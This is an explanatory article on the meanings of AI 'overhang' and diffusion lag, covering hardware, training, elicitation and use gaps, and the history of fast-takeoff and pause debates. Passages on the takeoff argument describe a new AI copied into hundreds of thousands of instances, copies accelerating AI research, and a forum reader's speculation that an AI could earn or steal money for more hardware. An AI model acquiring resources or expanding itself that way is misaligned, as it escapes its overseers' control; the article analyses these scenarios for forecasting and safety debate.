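# Capability overhang, deployment overhang and diffusion lag: what the terms mean and how they get confused

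## What is being compared: hardware, model ability, use and effect

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), an "overhang" is a large existing supply of something that people have not yet put to use. Writers have applied the word to computer chips, undiscovered abilities of AI models, and known abilities that people do not use. The AI company Anthropic introduced the narrower term "deployment overhang" in 2026 to mean that models can handle more autonomy than their users grant them. "Diffusion lag" comes from the economics of technology and is the delay between a technology becoming available and reaching a given level of use. All of these terms appear in arguments about how suddenly AI will change the world, but they support different conclusions.

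Writers use "overhang" to mean very different things. *Hardware overhang*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a world in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" when the software for them arrives. In March 2023, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4, Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 321* that the model "has a capability overhang" because neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of its abilities. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI defined the capability overhang as "the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value" that most people, businesses and countries get from them.

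AI Impacts compares chips with software, Clark compares a model's real abilities with those people know about, and OpenAI compares abilities with benefits. An overhang can be large in one sense and absent in another. For example, customers may ignore half of what a chatbot can do while every suitable chip in the world is busy. A forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, warned that many people misunderstand that phrase unless the speaker defines it, and proposed another meaning, that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

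### From chips to output

The meanings are easier to keep apart along a chain that runs from hardware to its eventual effect on the economy:

1. hardware in existence: all the chips that could train or run AI models;
2. hardware used: the chips that are doing so;
3. latent ability: what a trained model could do with the best help anyone could give it;
4. elicited ability: what people have shown that it can do;
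5. use: what people have it do in ordinary work;
6. effect: the change in output, cost or quality that results.

A model is a program that learns patterns from examples. In training, developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and post-training, which refines the result, for example with material from one field or with rewards for correct answers. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question. A prompt is the input a user gives the model. Scaffolding is software around the model that helps it carry out tasks, for instance by letting it plan ahead or use a calculator. People in the field use "compute" for both the chips and the calculations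 they perform.

Consider a law firm that reviews contracts with an AI product. A client wants to buy a company, and the lawyers have to find every clause, in 20,000 contracts, that lets the other side withdraw if the company changes hands. (The figures in this example are invented.)

In a hardware overhang, the chips to run many copies of a model are already in data centres before anyone has written a model good enough for the job. The vendor can then start a thousand copies on the day the developer finishes the model, and the law firm has its clauses the next morning. AI Impacts contrasts this with the case in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The firm would then be bidding for a few expensive copies. The chips in a hardware overhang may have been in use for training. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the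 website If Anyone Builds It, points out that if computing power limits the building of AI systems more than the running of them, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware, which can then run large numbers of copies. In a training overhang, the developer has used only a small part of the money and chips within its reach, so a much larger training run could follow soon and give the vendor a more able model to sell.

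Once a model exists, it may be able to do more than anyone has yet got it to do. In the vendor's first trial, the model is given a one-sentence prompt and finds 70 of the 100 relevant clauses in a test set. An engineer then rewrites the prompt, adds a tool that looks up defined terms, and has the model check its own list. It now finds 92. The weights haven't changed, so the model was already able to find the extra 22 clauses, given the better setup. The elicitation gap on the day of the first trial was therefore at least 22 clauses. It may have been larger, since nobody knows what a better engineer would have achieved, so any figure for latent ability is an estimate.

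Gains of this kind are well documented and often cheap. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques applied after the initial training, including prompting methods, tools and scaffolding. They estimated that most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning (a further round of training on a narrower set of material) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) covers 72 runs in which capable models wrote scaffolding for a small one, GPT-5.4-mini, on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Every run beat the small model's unaided score, by an average of 0.275, compared with a typical spread of 0.036 between repeated runs.

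It is less clear that all of this gain was latent in the small model. The builder worked out the structure of the task in advance and wrote it into the scaffolding, much as a senior lawyer might write a checklist thorough enough for a trainee to follow, so some of the competence is the builder's. Similarly, if the vendor trains the model on 50,000 labelled contracts and it now finds 97 clauses, it is unclear whether the vendor has drawn out an ability or added one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a test: training elicits capability if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour already accessible to it, and creates capability if it makes new behaviour accessible. The distinction is sensible in principle, but applying it requires deciding how rarely a model may produce a behaviour before that behaviour stops counting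 as accessible, and the size of the elicitation gap depends on that decision.

The next gap is a use gap, within the firm itself. The product finds 92 clauses, but the partners allow it on only two matters in ten, and there only for summaries. A review in the online law journal Jotwell uses nearly the same example to explain the stages that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish in the spread of a technology: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the adoption of the tool by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. If the developer has a stronger model that it does not sell, there is also a release gap, which the firm cannot close.

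Finally, suppose the partners change their minds and run every contract through the product, while the associates still read every contract themselves. The firm now uses the product fully, but the hours worked are the same as before, so it still has a value gap, the difference between what the model can demonstrably do and the benefit the firm gets from it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang*, a report from the same month as its essay, defines the overhang by how typical users use AI tools. That is a use gap, whereas the essay described a value gap. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, criticised the company for treating heavier use of ChatGPT's reasoning functions as if it were higher productivity. The associates in the example would score well on such a measure even though they work the same hours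 as before.

Low use may also mean that the product works less well than the tests suggested. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical value because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Real contracts, for example, can be crooked scans with handwritten amendments. If the model finds only 60 clauses in those, lawyers who decline to rely on it are leaving much less of its ability unused than the score of 92 implies. Narayanan's lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology* make the more general point that evaluating a model does not establish whether a product built on it is useful.

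### Gaps and lags

A gap and a lag measure the distance between the same two curves in different ways. On a chart over time, one rising line shows what models can do, and a lower rising line shows what people have them do. The gap is the vertical distance between the lines on a given date. The lag is the horizontal distance, which is how long the lower line takes to reach a level the upper line reached earlier. If a model can now do legal work that would take a person ten hours, and a firm gives it work that would take three, the gap is seven hours. If models could first do the three-hour work a year ago, the lag is twelve months.

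How quickly the gap could close depends on what stands in the way, which neither number measures. A hardware overhang is a stock of unused capacity that its owners can put to use at once by loading new software onto chips they already have. Undiscovered ability may be similar, since a better prompt is easy to copy once someone has found it. The law firm can't remove its delay at once, because it has to check the product against its confidentiality duties, obtain clients' consent, train its staff and perhaps change how it bills. More money would speed up some of these steps, but some cannot begin until others have finished.

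The distinction matters for the arithmetic too, because a gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months and that use follows the same path *L* months later. At time *t*, ability is proportional to 2^(*t*/*d*) and use to 2^((*t*−*L*)/*d*). Dividing one by the other gives

ability ÷ use = 2^(*L*/*d*).

The most common source for *d* is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) relied on METR's older estimate that this length doubles roughly every seven months. By November 2026 the figure was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With a lag of twelve months, the ratio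 is about 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months and 8 if it is four. A firm that was a year behind both before and after the acceleration has gone from using about a third of the available ability to using an eighth, although it has not become slower to adopt new models.

If use lags ability by one year, the ratio of ability to use equals one year's growth in ability. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an earlier METR update, put that growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, so the ratio for a one-year lag would have risen from about 3 to about 10. The gap in hours grows even if growth in ability doesn't accelerate. At a doubling time of seven months, a firm that gives the model three-hour tasks when it could do ten-hour ones will, a year later, be giving it ten-hour tasks when it could do 33-hour ones. The gap will have grown from seven hours to 23,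 although the ratio and the lag are unchanged.

The formula 2^(*L*/*d*) is older than the debate about AI. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, distinguished the technology in practice from a "theoretical level", the level that would prevail if new techniques spread instantly. In their simpler model, the theoretical level grows at a constant rate λ, and the technology in practice equals the theoretical level of *w* years earlier. The theoretical level is therefore e^(λ*w*) times the level in practice, which is the same formula in different notation. The lag *w* shrinks as the people who decide on new techniques become better educated. Their evidence came from American agriculture, where farmers with more schooling had tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier.

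Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with the constant lag. It implies that people wait equally long whether the techniques they are neglecting would earn them a little or a great deal. Their alternative model has practice improve at a speed proportional to its distance from theory:

d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*),

where *T* is the theoretical level, *A* is the level in practice, and φ rises with education. In the long run practice then grows as fast as theory, and the ratio *T*/*A* settles at 1 + λ/φ. To compare the two models, choose φ so that the ratio is again 3.3 when ability doubles every seven months. If the doubling time falls to four months, the ratio eventually settles at about 5 instead of 8, and the lag shortens from twelve months to a little over nine. The gap has widened even though adopters have become quicker. The models also part ways if ability stops improving. With a constant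 lag, use catches up completely twelve months later. In the alternative model the remaining difference halves about every 16 months and never quite disappears. For AI the alternative seems the more believable of the two, since a law firm has more reason to hurry when its competitors can save thousands of hours. A figure such as 8 is therefore better read as what happens if nobody responds to the growing reward.

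The other assumption is that one scale can measure both ability and use, with a given ratio meaning the same thing everywhere on it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this for METR's scale with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, while above that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 3.3-fold gap among short tasks may amount to very little.

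Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update that Newsroom America described, METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, has brought large gains where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Some questions in a law firm's work are easy to check, such as whether a contract contains a particular clause. Whether the client should go ahead with the purchase is a matter of judgement, and a lawyer who doesn't give that question to a model may not be lagging at all. The update draws on evaluations of public models, so any stronger systems that developers keep to themselves would add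 a release gap.

Measurement error matters more for some parts of the formula than for others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift a ratio of 3.3 to between 2.9 and 3.7. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A lag calculated by comparing the level of ability with the level of use is subject to that error. At a doubling time of seven months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to more than eight months of progress, or most of the twelve-month lag assumed above.

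## 2010–2020: hardware waiting for software

The idea of a hardware overhang came out of an argument about when human-level AI would arrive. Futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff had predicted the date from trends in computer chips. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) summarised their reasoning. They expected hardware to keep improving exponentially until processing power beyond that of the human brain was inexpensive. Researchers would then probably write software with broadly human-level abilities within two decades, so human-level AI should exist before 2060. The "singularity" in the title is the upheaval that many of these writers expected next, usually through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people could.

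The day after presenting the paper, Anders Sandberg explained its argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He noted that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to software, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to write an intelligent program. Past progress partly supported them. Faster machines had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suggested that AI may depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to follow one another, in which case 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten.

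Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen just after somebody built the first human-level AI. If hardware had been the obstacle, the first system would run on about the largest computer its makers could afford, leaving little computing power for a second. If software had been the obstacle, hardware would have kept improving for years beyond what one such system needs. Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang", which allows "many copies (or fast or big versions) immediately afterwards".

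The size of this overhang depends on how late the software is. Suppose that the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. If the software arrives ten years after the budget could first afford the hardware for one copy, the same budget can run about 100 copies. After twenty years it can run about 10,000, and after thirty about a million. (This is the formula 2^(*L*/*d*) again, where *L* is now the delay of software behind hardware.) Without an overhang, a project that could afford only one copy when the software arrived would have to wait twenty years to run 10,000 on the same budget.

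Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would be relatively gradual, since at first it could grow only as fast as the hardware, and that a late one would be sharp. He thought it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth. To avoid the late, sharp case, he considered slowing Moore's law, which he doubted anyone would want to do, and speeding up the development of brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer. But problems in neuroscience might stall emulation, and then it too would arrive when a large stock of hardware was already available.

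### What counted as an overhang

Later writers kept the scenario but changed the definition. Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, as did Shulman, emphasised speed. She wrote that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time someone has designed it "there may be hardware sufficient to run AI's at far more than human speeds". LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, gives her later chapter with Luke Muehlhauser, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), as the reference for its wiki page on the subject.

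*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), by Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined "computing overhang" as "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power available to run human-level artificial intelligences". This would arise if Moore's law continued while the algorithms proved "fiendishly difficult". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, listed hardware overhang among several reasons why AI might advance quickly from human level to something far beyond it.

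LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, most of it written in October 2012, had meanwhile defined the term differently. On that definition, an overhang exists when "new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before". AI Impacts' July 2018 page on hardware overhang returned to the earlier meaning, in which people can divert "large quantities of computing hardware" to powerful AI once someone has written the software.

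The LessWrong definition describes a change in efficiency, while the AI Impacts definition describes an amount of hardware at one moment. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the computation a program needs by a factor of 1,000, but the program still fills the world's largest data centre. This meets the LessWrong definition but not the AI Impacts one, because nobody can run a second copy. Now suppose a developer uses familiar algorithms to train a model on 20,000 chips, and the model runs on one. This meets the AI Impacts definition, even though no algorithm has become more efficient. The LessWrong contributors made the difference harder to see by going straight on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind. They wrote that an overhang for AGI means the system needs only a small fraction of the hardware that is easily available.

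The example of the 20,000 chips also shows a gap in the 2010 argument. Shulman and Sandberg expected no spare capacity if hardware was the obstacle, because the first human-level AI would need all the available hardware just to run. But training a modern model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, so an overhang can appear even if software never lagged behind hardware. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog thought this mismatch worth noticing because, after a single training run, anyone with the weights could run many copies of a model with an ability nobody had before. The commenter added that people now used "overhang" less often in this sense. In later debates it often meant a training overhang.

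### From one copy to many

The argument from a hardware overhang to a fast takeoff runs as follows:

1. When the first human-level AI appears, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of it.
2. Copying it costs almost nothing. A new human expert takes decades to raise and train, while a new copy of a program takes as long as a file transfer.
3. The owner can get hold of the hardware, by using the machines that trained the system, renting others, or persuading their owners to switch.
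4. One system therefore becomes very many within days or weeks.
5. The copies work on AI itself, so the next improvement comes sooner, and the one after that sooner still.

AI Impacts stopped at the fourth step and added that a large number of systems "might amplify the impact" of human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected the AI population to surpass the human one quickly, and thought the copies might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

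The third step is less secure than the second. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a thread from a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant considered whether a new AI could earn or steal money for more hardware. The participant thought this would make a great difference to nine people in a basement, but not to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would already have most of what money can buy. The same reader suspected that the hardware overhang had probably been used up already, and pointed out that it could happen only once.

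Suppose, to use round, invented figures, that a developer trains a model with 5×10^26 arithmetic operations over 90 days. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the training cluster performs about 6.4×10^19 operations a second. Suppose also that the model uses 10^12 weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 2×10^12 operations. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second then needs about 10^14 operations a second, so the cluster could run about 640,000 copies on the day training ends.

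The number of weights matters less to this result than it seems to. Training costs about six operations per weight for each token of training text: two to process the token and about four to work out how the weights should change. If *P* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *T* the length of the run in seconds and *r* the speed of a copy in tokens per second, then

copies = (6*PD*/*T*) ÷ (2*Pr*) = 3*D*/(*Tr*).

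*P* cancels. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text in the same time, needs a cluster ten times as large, and that cluster runs the same number of copies. In practice developers give larger models more text, so the number of copies tends to rise. (The formula fits pre-training. Reinforcement learning spends much of its computing on having the model write text, which changes the ratio.)

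The calculation leaves out several things. The most important is probably memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. To produce a token, the chips must fetch every weight in use. At one byte per weight that is 10^12 bytes, so a copy running alone at 50 tokens a second would need 50 trillion bytes a second. Operators get around this by fetching the weights once and using them for many copies. But each copy also keeps a record of the text it has read so far, which the chips must store and fetch separately. With long documents, the memory can fill up while much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. Memory limits slow training less, because training processes all the tokens of a passage together. If the cluster ran copies at only a fifth of its training pace, the count would fall from 640,000 to about 130,000. Running a model tolerates less precise arithmetic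 than training it, which would raise the count. The calculation also doesn't subtract any chips the developer needs to serve customers or train its next model.

A LessWrong post by the pseudonymous devrandom, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), reached a larger number using the specifications of a real system. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By devrandom's figures, one such chip could produce about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, and a useful copy needed 40 tokens a second. That makes 50 copies per chip and 1.2 million on the cluster. The post rounded this to a million and applied it to a future AGI. The invented example gives a fairly similar result, about 800,000 copies at the same speed. Both estimates have the same weakness, because a throughput of 2,000 tokens a second depends on serving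 many copies together and falls as each copy's text gets longer.

Commenters mostly accepted the arithmetic and argued about what a million copies could do. One asked why, if work on AI research is so valuable, far more of the world's eight billion-plus people aren't already doing it. Another thought that combining many calls to a model had so far made it only slightly smarter, so a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 would not add up to a GPT-7. Devrandom's main answer was that all the copies can immediately share anything one of them learns through fine-tuning, which no group of people can do. A critic replied that identical copies might also share the same blind spots. The number of copies is therefore little help in judging the fifth step unless one also knows how well research divides among them.

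### Attempts to measure it

Nobody can measure the overhang for a human-level AI before one exists, so people have looked for similar cases in older software. The LessWrong page relied on a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which described progress on a standard production-planning problem. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving it. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

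The example shows how much waste old algorithms can contain, but it's much weaker evidence for a sudden change. A factor of 43,000 over 15 years is a doubling roughly every twelve months, which is fast but could be entirely gradual. It would count as an overhang in the sense of the takeoff argument only if most of the gain arrived at once, and the two end points don't show whether it did. A planning program is also useful at every stage, unlike an AI that does nothing of value until its last component is in place.

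In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how strong a modern chess program would have been on old computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 chips built specially for chess. Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and limited the number of positions it could examine in each game to imitate a slower machine. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of the program and a series of older programs, and matched the results to computer speeds and then to calendar years. He put the error in his estimates of computing power at perhaps 20%, and the dates could be off by up to two years.

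Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850 on the Elo scale of playing strength, at 68 million instructions a second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, which went on sale in 1994, runs about 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. The gap between old and new programs was at most slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap was smaller on still older machines, because no algorithm can do much with very little hardware.

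In Hippke's terms, this measures how badly people used the machines they had, which is overhang in LessWrong's sense. It also translates easily into the other sense. Had Stockfish appeared suddenly in 1997, it could have played at Kasparov's level on ordinary desktop computers all over the world, while IBM had one Deep Blue. Hippke suspected that future algorithms would use the hardware of 2020 better by a similar factor of 100 to 1,000. For AI in general, that is a guess from a single game, and he said he wanted to repeat the test on tasks such as speech and image recognition.

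The chess result has problems too. In a comment below the post, Hippke acknowledged that his test gave the program a gigabyte of memory. A 486 could have used that much, but it was almost unheard of at the time, so the program would have played worse on a 1994 owner's machine. Programs based on neural networks, which are closer to current AI, also did worse on slow machines than Stockfish did. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice the computing power to reach a rating of 3000, and Hippke noted that an old computer may be unable to run a large network at all. And if programmers needed years of test games on faster machines to find the better algorithms, nobody could have written Stockfish in 1994, even though the hardware could have run it.

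The forum post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed comparing the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, on its original hardware, with a recent Stockfish on modern hardware, and then running a modern program on the old machine. If modern programs are strong partly because they were designed for large computers, some of the apparent progress in algorithms is really adaptation to hardware. The comparison also needed an old program running on a new machine, but such cases were hard to find. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reported searching a large public rating list without finding one.

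### Whether weaker systems use the chips first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) disagreed with the 2010 picture, in which computers keep improving but there is almost no intelligent software to run on them. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. That system would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on growth and military power as AGI itself. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

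For hardware, this means that an AI somewhat below human level is already worth running in large numbers. Its owners buy chips for it and other firms bid for the same chips, so by the time a better system arrives, the price of computing reflects what the weaker one can earn, and no cheap hardware is left unused. The argument also covers an overhang from training. Before anyone trains a human-level model and discovers that a million copies fit on the cluster, someone will have trained a slightly worse model and run a million copies of it. A late but smooth transition, which Sandberg found hard to imagine, then becomes possible. Devrandom granted part of this in 2024, conceding that the overhang at the critical moment would be smaller if a group of weaker models could do the work of an AGI at a higher hardware cost per instance.

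Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, responded to the essay line by line in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that precursors always exist but denied that they need to matter. He wrote that a nearly critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago an hour before the first critical one and produced no useful power. Chimpanzees, similarly, have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of their effect on the environment. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would gain little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines.

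Yudkowsky's last point is stronger against Christiano's claim about economic growth than against the claim about hardware. Companies can use every available chip to run weak systems or train new ones long before national statistics show any effect, as long as investors expect a return. His comparison with chimpanzees is relevant to hardware, though, because if an AI slightly below some threshold were nearly useless, nobody would buy many chips to run it, and the existing stock would be available when a better one appeared. The disagreement about hardware is therefore over whether the value of AI rises steadily with its ability or stays close to zero until late.

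By 2026 AI was useful enough to compete for hardware, and reports of shortages of chips, memory and electric power make it unlikely that much suitable equipment stands idle. There could still be a hardware overhang, because AI Impacts' definition covers hardware that people can divert, and a busy chip can be diverted. A company whose data centres run one model for its customers can load a better one onto the same machines, with as many copies as the memory allows. Unlike in the picture of 2010, the company gives up the work of the old model, so it gains only the difference between the two. That difference may be small, or it may be large if the new model can do without supervision what the old one could not. Chips waiting in a warehouse for a power connection also count as existing hardware under the definition, but they can't run anything yet.

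Most of the world's other computers are idle for much of the day, and the LessWrong page counted distributed computing among the resources available to a new AI. But Hippke wrote that if AGI depends on special chips with large memories, the vast amount of older hardware is of no use, and the overhang is smaller until factories make more of those chips. At one byte per weight, the model in the worked example would need a trillion bytes. About 60 laptops with 16 gigabytes each could just hold it, with no room for the text it was working on, and they would have to exchange results over ordinary internet connections for every token.

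The amount of spare hardware may also change. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* judged it plausible that the compute overhang was lower at the time of writing than it would be later, and that this favoured a slower, more continuous takeoff. Its reasoning resembles Sandberg's case for early singularities. New computing technologies, or a sudden rise in hardware spending, could increase the supply of computing power faster than existing AI systems could use it.

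## 2020–2023: training runs that could grow fast, and the dispute over a pause

Writers in the 2010s imagined that there would be spare computers ready to run an AI once someone wrote it. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a LessWrong post by Andy Jones, applied the idea to training in 2020, soon after OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Jones defined an overhang as a time when people have long had the means to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) but haven't, because nobody has realised that they could. When somebody does, the result is much more capable than anyone expected. He worried that this was already the situation, and expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with "timelines measured in months".

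Jones's argument was mostly about money. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, very roughly $100 billion a year for the three companies. A run 100 times larger than GPT-3 might cost $1 billion, or 1% of that total.

It might also cost much less. The $5 million figure was based on a price of about $1,000 for a petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. GPT-3 took about 3,600 of these. Jones calculated that gaming cards could in principle supply them for $25 each, and at that price a run 100 times the size of GPT-3 would cost only $9 million. He suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from getting near that figure, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

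Jones also looked for limits other than money. He estimated that GPT-3 had used about 500 chips for a year, worth about 1% of the quarterly data-centre sales of Nvidia, the main supplier. If several companies scaled up 100-fold at once, they could buy up the whole supply, and factories can't expand in a few months. Linking 500,000 chips together would also be much harder than linking 500. There was also a forecast that the steady gains from making such models larger would break down at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, less than three times what GPT-3 used. Jones thought that training on longer passages might move this limit. A commenter replied that the real shortage was of text to train on.

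The prediction failed. Nine months later, nobody had announced a run close to 100 times the size of GPT-3, and Jones called his post "shrill". He still believed the money was available, but convincing the people who controlled it had been "much harder than I thought". Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had argued in a comment that they were reluctant because Google's AI researchers were too focused on products to gamble on larger models, while DeepMind, its sister laboratory, expected to reach AGI by reproducing the brain module by module. About two years later he thought both had moved enormously towards larger models. A training overhang can evidently last for years if the people with the money don't believe in spending it on larger runs.

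Training budgets then grew more steadily than Jones had feared. A commenter in a later debate put the growth of the largest runs at about threefold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes a little over four years, and spending that started at $5 million in 2020 would reach $1 billion in about 2025. According to a later note on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, OpenAI made up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025 alone. Such deals also pay for running models, so they reveal little about the cost of any single training run. But a company that has already committed this much has much less room to surprise everyone by spending 100 times more.

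Another of Gwern's comments connected the older and newer meanings of overhang. He used "neural net overhang" to mean that the hardware used to train a model can then run a great many copies of it. One reader found the high cost of training reassuring, because it would stop a model from quickly retraining itself into something better. Gwern answered that a model doesn't need to retrain from scratch, because it can learn a related task from a few examples. He added that its owner can use it to train compressed versions, some of which need perhaps a hundredth of the computing.

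### What Altman meant by "compute overhang"

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the term in an argument about how fast to develop AI. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and the takeoff after it to be slow. Shorter timelines, he argued, made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang" and also seemed to make coordination easier.

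Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what Altman meant. One was fairly sure he had in mind chips for running AI. On this reading, if people put off work on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that a small cluster, or even a laptop, could probably run it. This is close to Sandberg's 2010 argument. Another reader thought Altman had it backwards. Developers could still spend far more on training over the next few years, so if AGI came soon, it would arrive before that increase in spending, and the overhang would be "uncontroversially quite large".

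Both can be right. Suppose, using invented figures, a developer reaches AGI in 2025 with a run costing $100 million, when it could have raised $10 billion. Its next run can be 100 times larger at once, so the training overhang is large. Suppose instead that developers reach AGI only in 2035, after raising their spending to the most that anyone can afford. The training overhang has disappeared. But if the price of computing has halved every 18 months, the same money can run about 100 times as many copies of a given model as in 2025, so the hardware overhang has grown.

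Zach Stein-Perlman wrote *Taboo "compute overhang"* in 2023 because he had recently seen researchers define the term in several ways. When he asked some friends for their definitions, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless. He explained in the comments that people with arbitrarily good methods could train a human-level AI on very little hardware, so it doesn't matter whether there is "enough" in that sense. Forecasters need to know how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could choose to use, so his own candidate definition was the training overhang.

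A commenter objected that this had little to do with the speed of takeoff after AGI, which was the subject when Bostrom used the term, and proposed two concepts. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody could find a way to AGI while the largest training runs could still quickly be made bigger. This could be because known methods would already be enough at a scale short of a Manhattan Project, or because they would be enough with an insight that researchers have a realistic chance of finding. The post-AGI overhang is the difference in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design that AI-assisted research could soon discover, trained with the same amount of computing.

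On the pre-AGI definition, short timelines mean a large overhang, because AGI arrives while training runs can still grow a lot. On the post-AGI definition, the commenter found it "quite straightforward" that short timelines mean a smaller overhang, and guessed that this might be what Altman had meant. The reasoning is presumably that developers who reach AGI early will have trained it with less computing, which leaves less for a better design to exploit. But if the extra years before a late AGI go into better algorithms, it may waste less of its computing than an early one would have, and leave less room for improvement.

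The LessWrong readers also noticed that "ten-year timelines" can mean either that researchers need ten years of continuous work to build AGI, or that they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. Altman's sentence makes most sense as a warning about stopping. But in the same essay he wrote that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing used for new models, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important. When he later sought money for new chip factories, critics asked why someone who worried about an overhang would want to add to it.

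### How a pause could store up a jump

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it. That September Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hosted an online debate about pausing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, many of the participants had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one to argue for a simple six-month pause.

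One objection to a pause was that it would create an overhang. Astral Codex Ten argued that a pause would slightly slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would have fewer large models to test algorithms on, and would not slow hardware at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use everything that had become available in the meantime, and six months of progress would arrive in "one giant jump". Gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they face more powerful ones.

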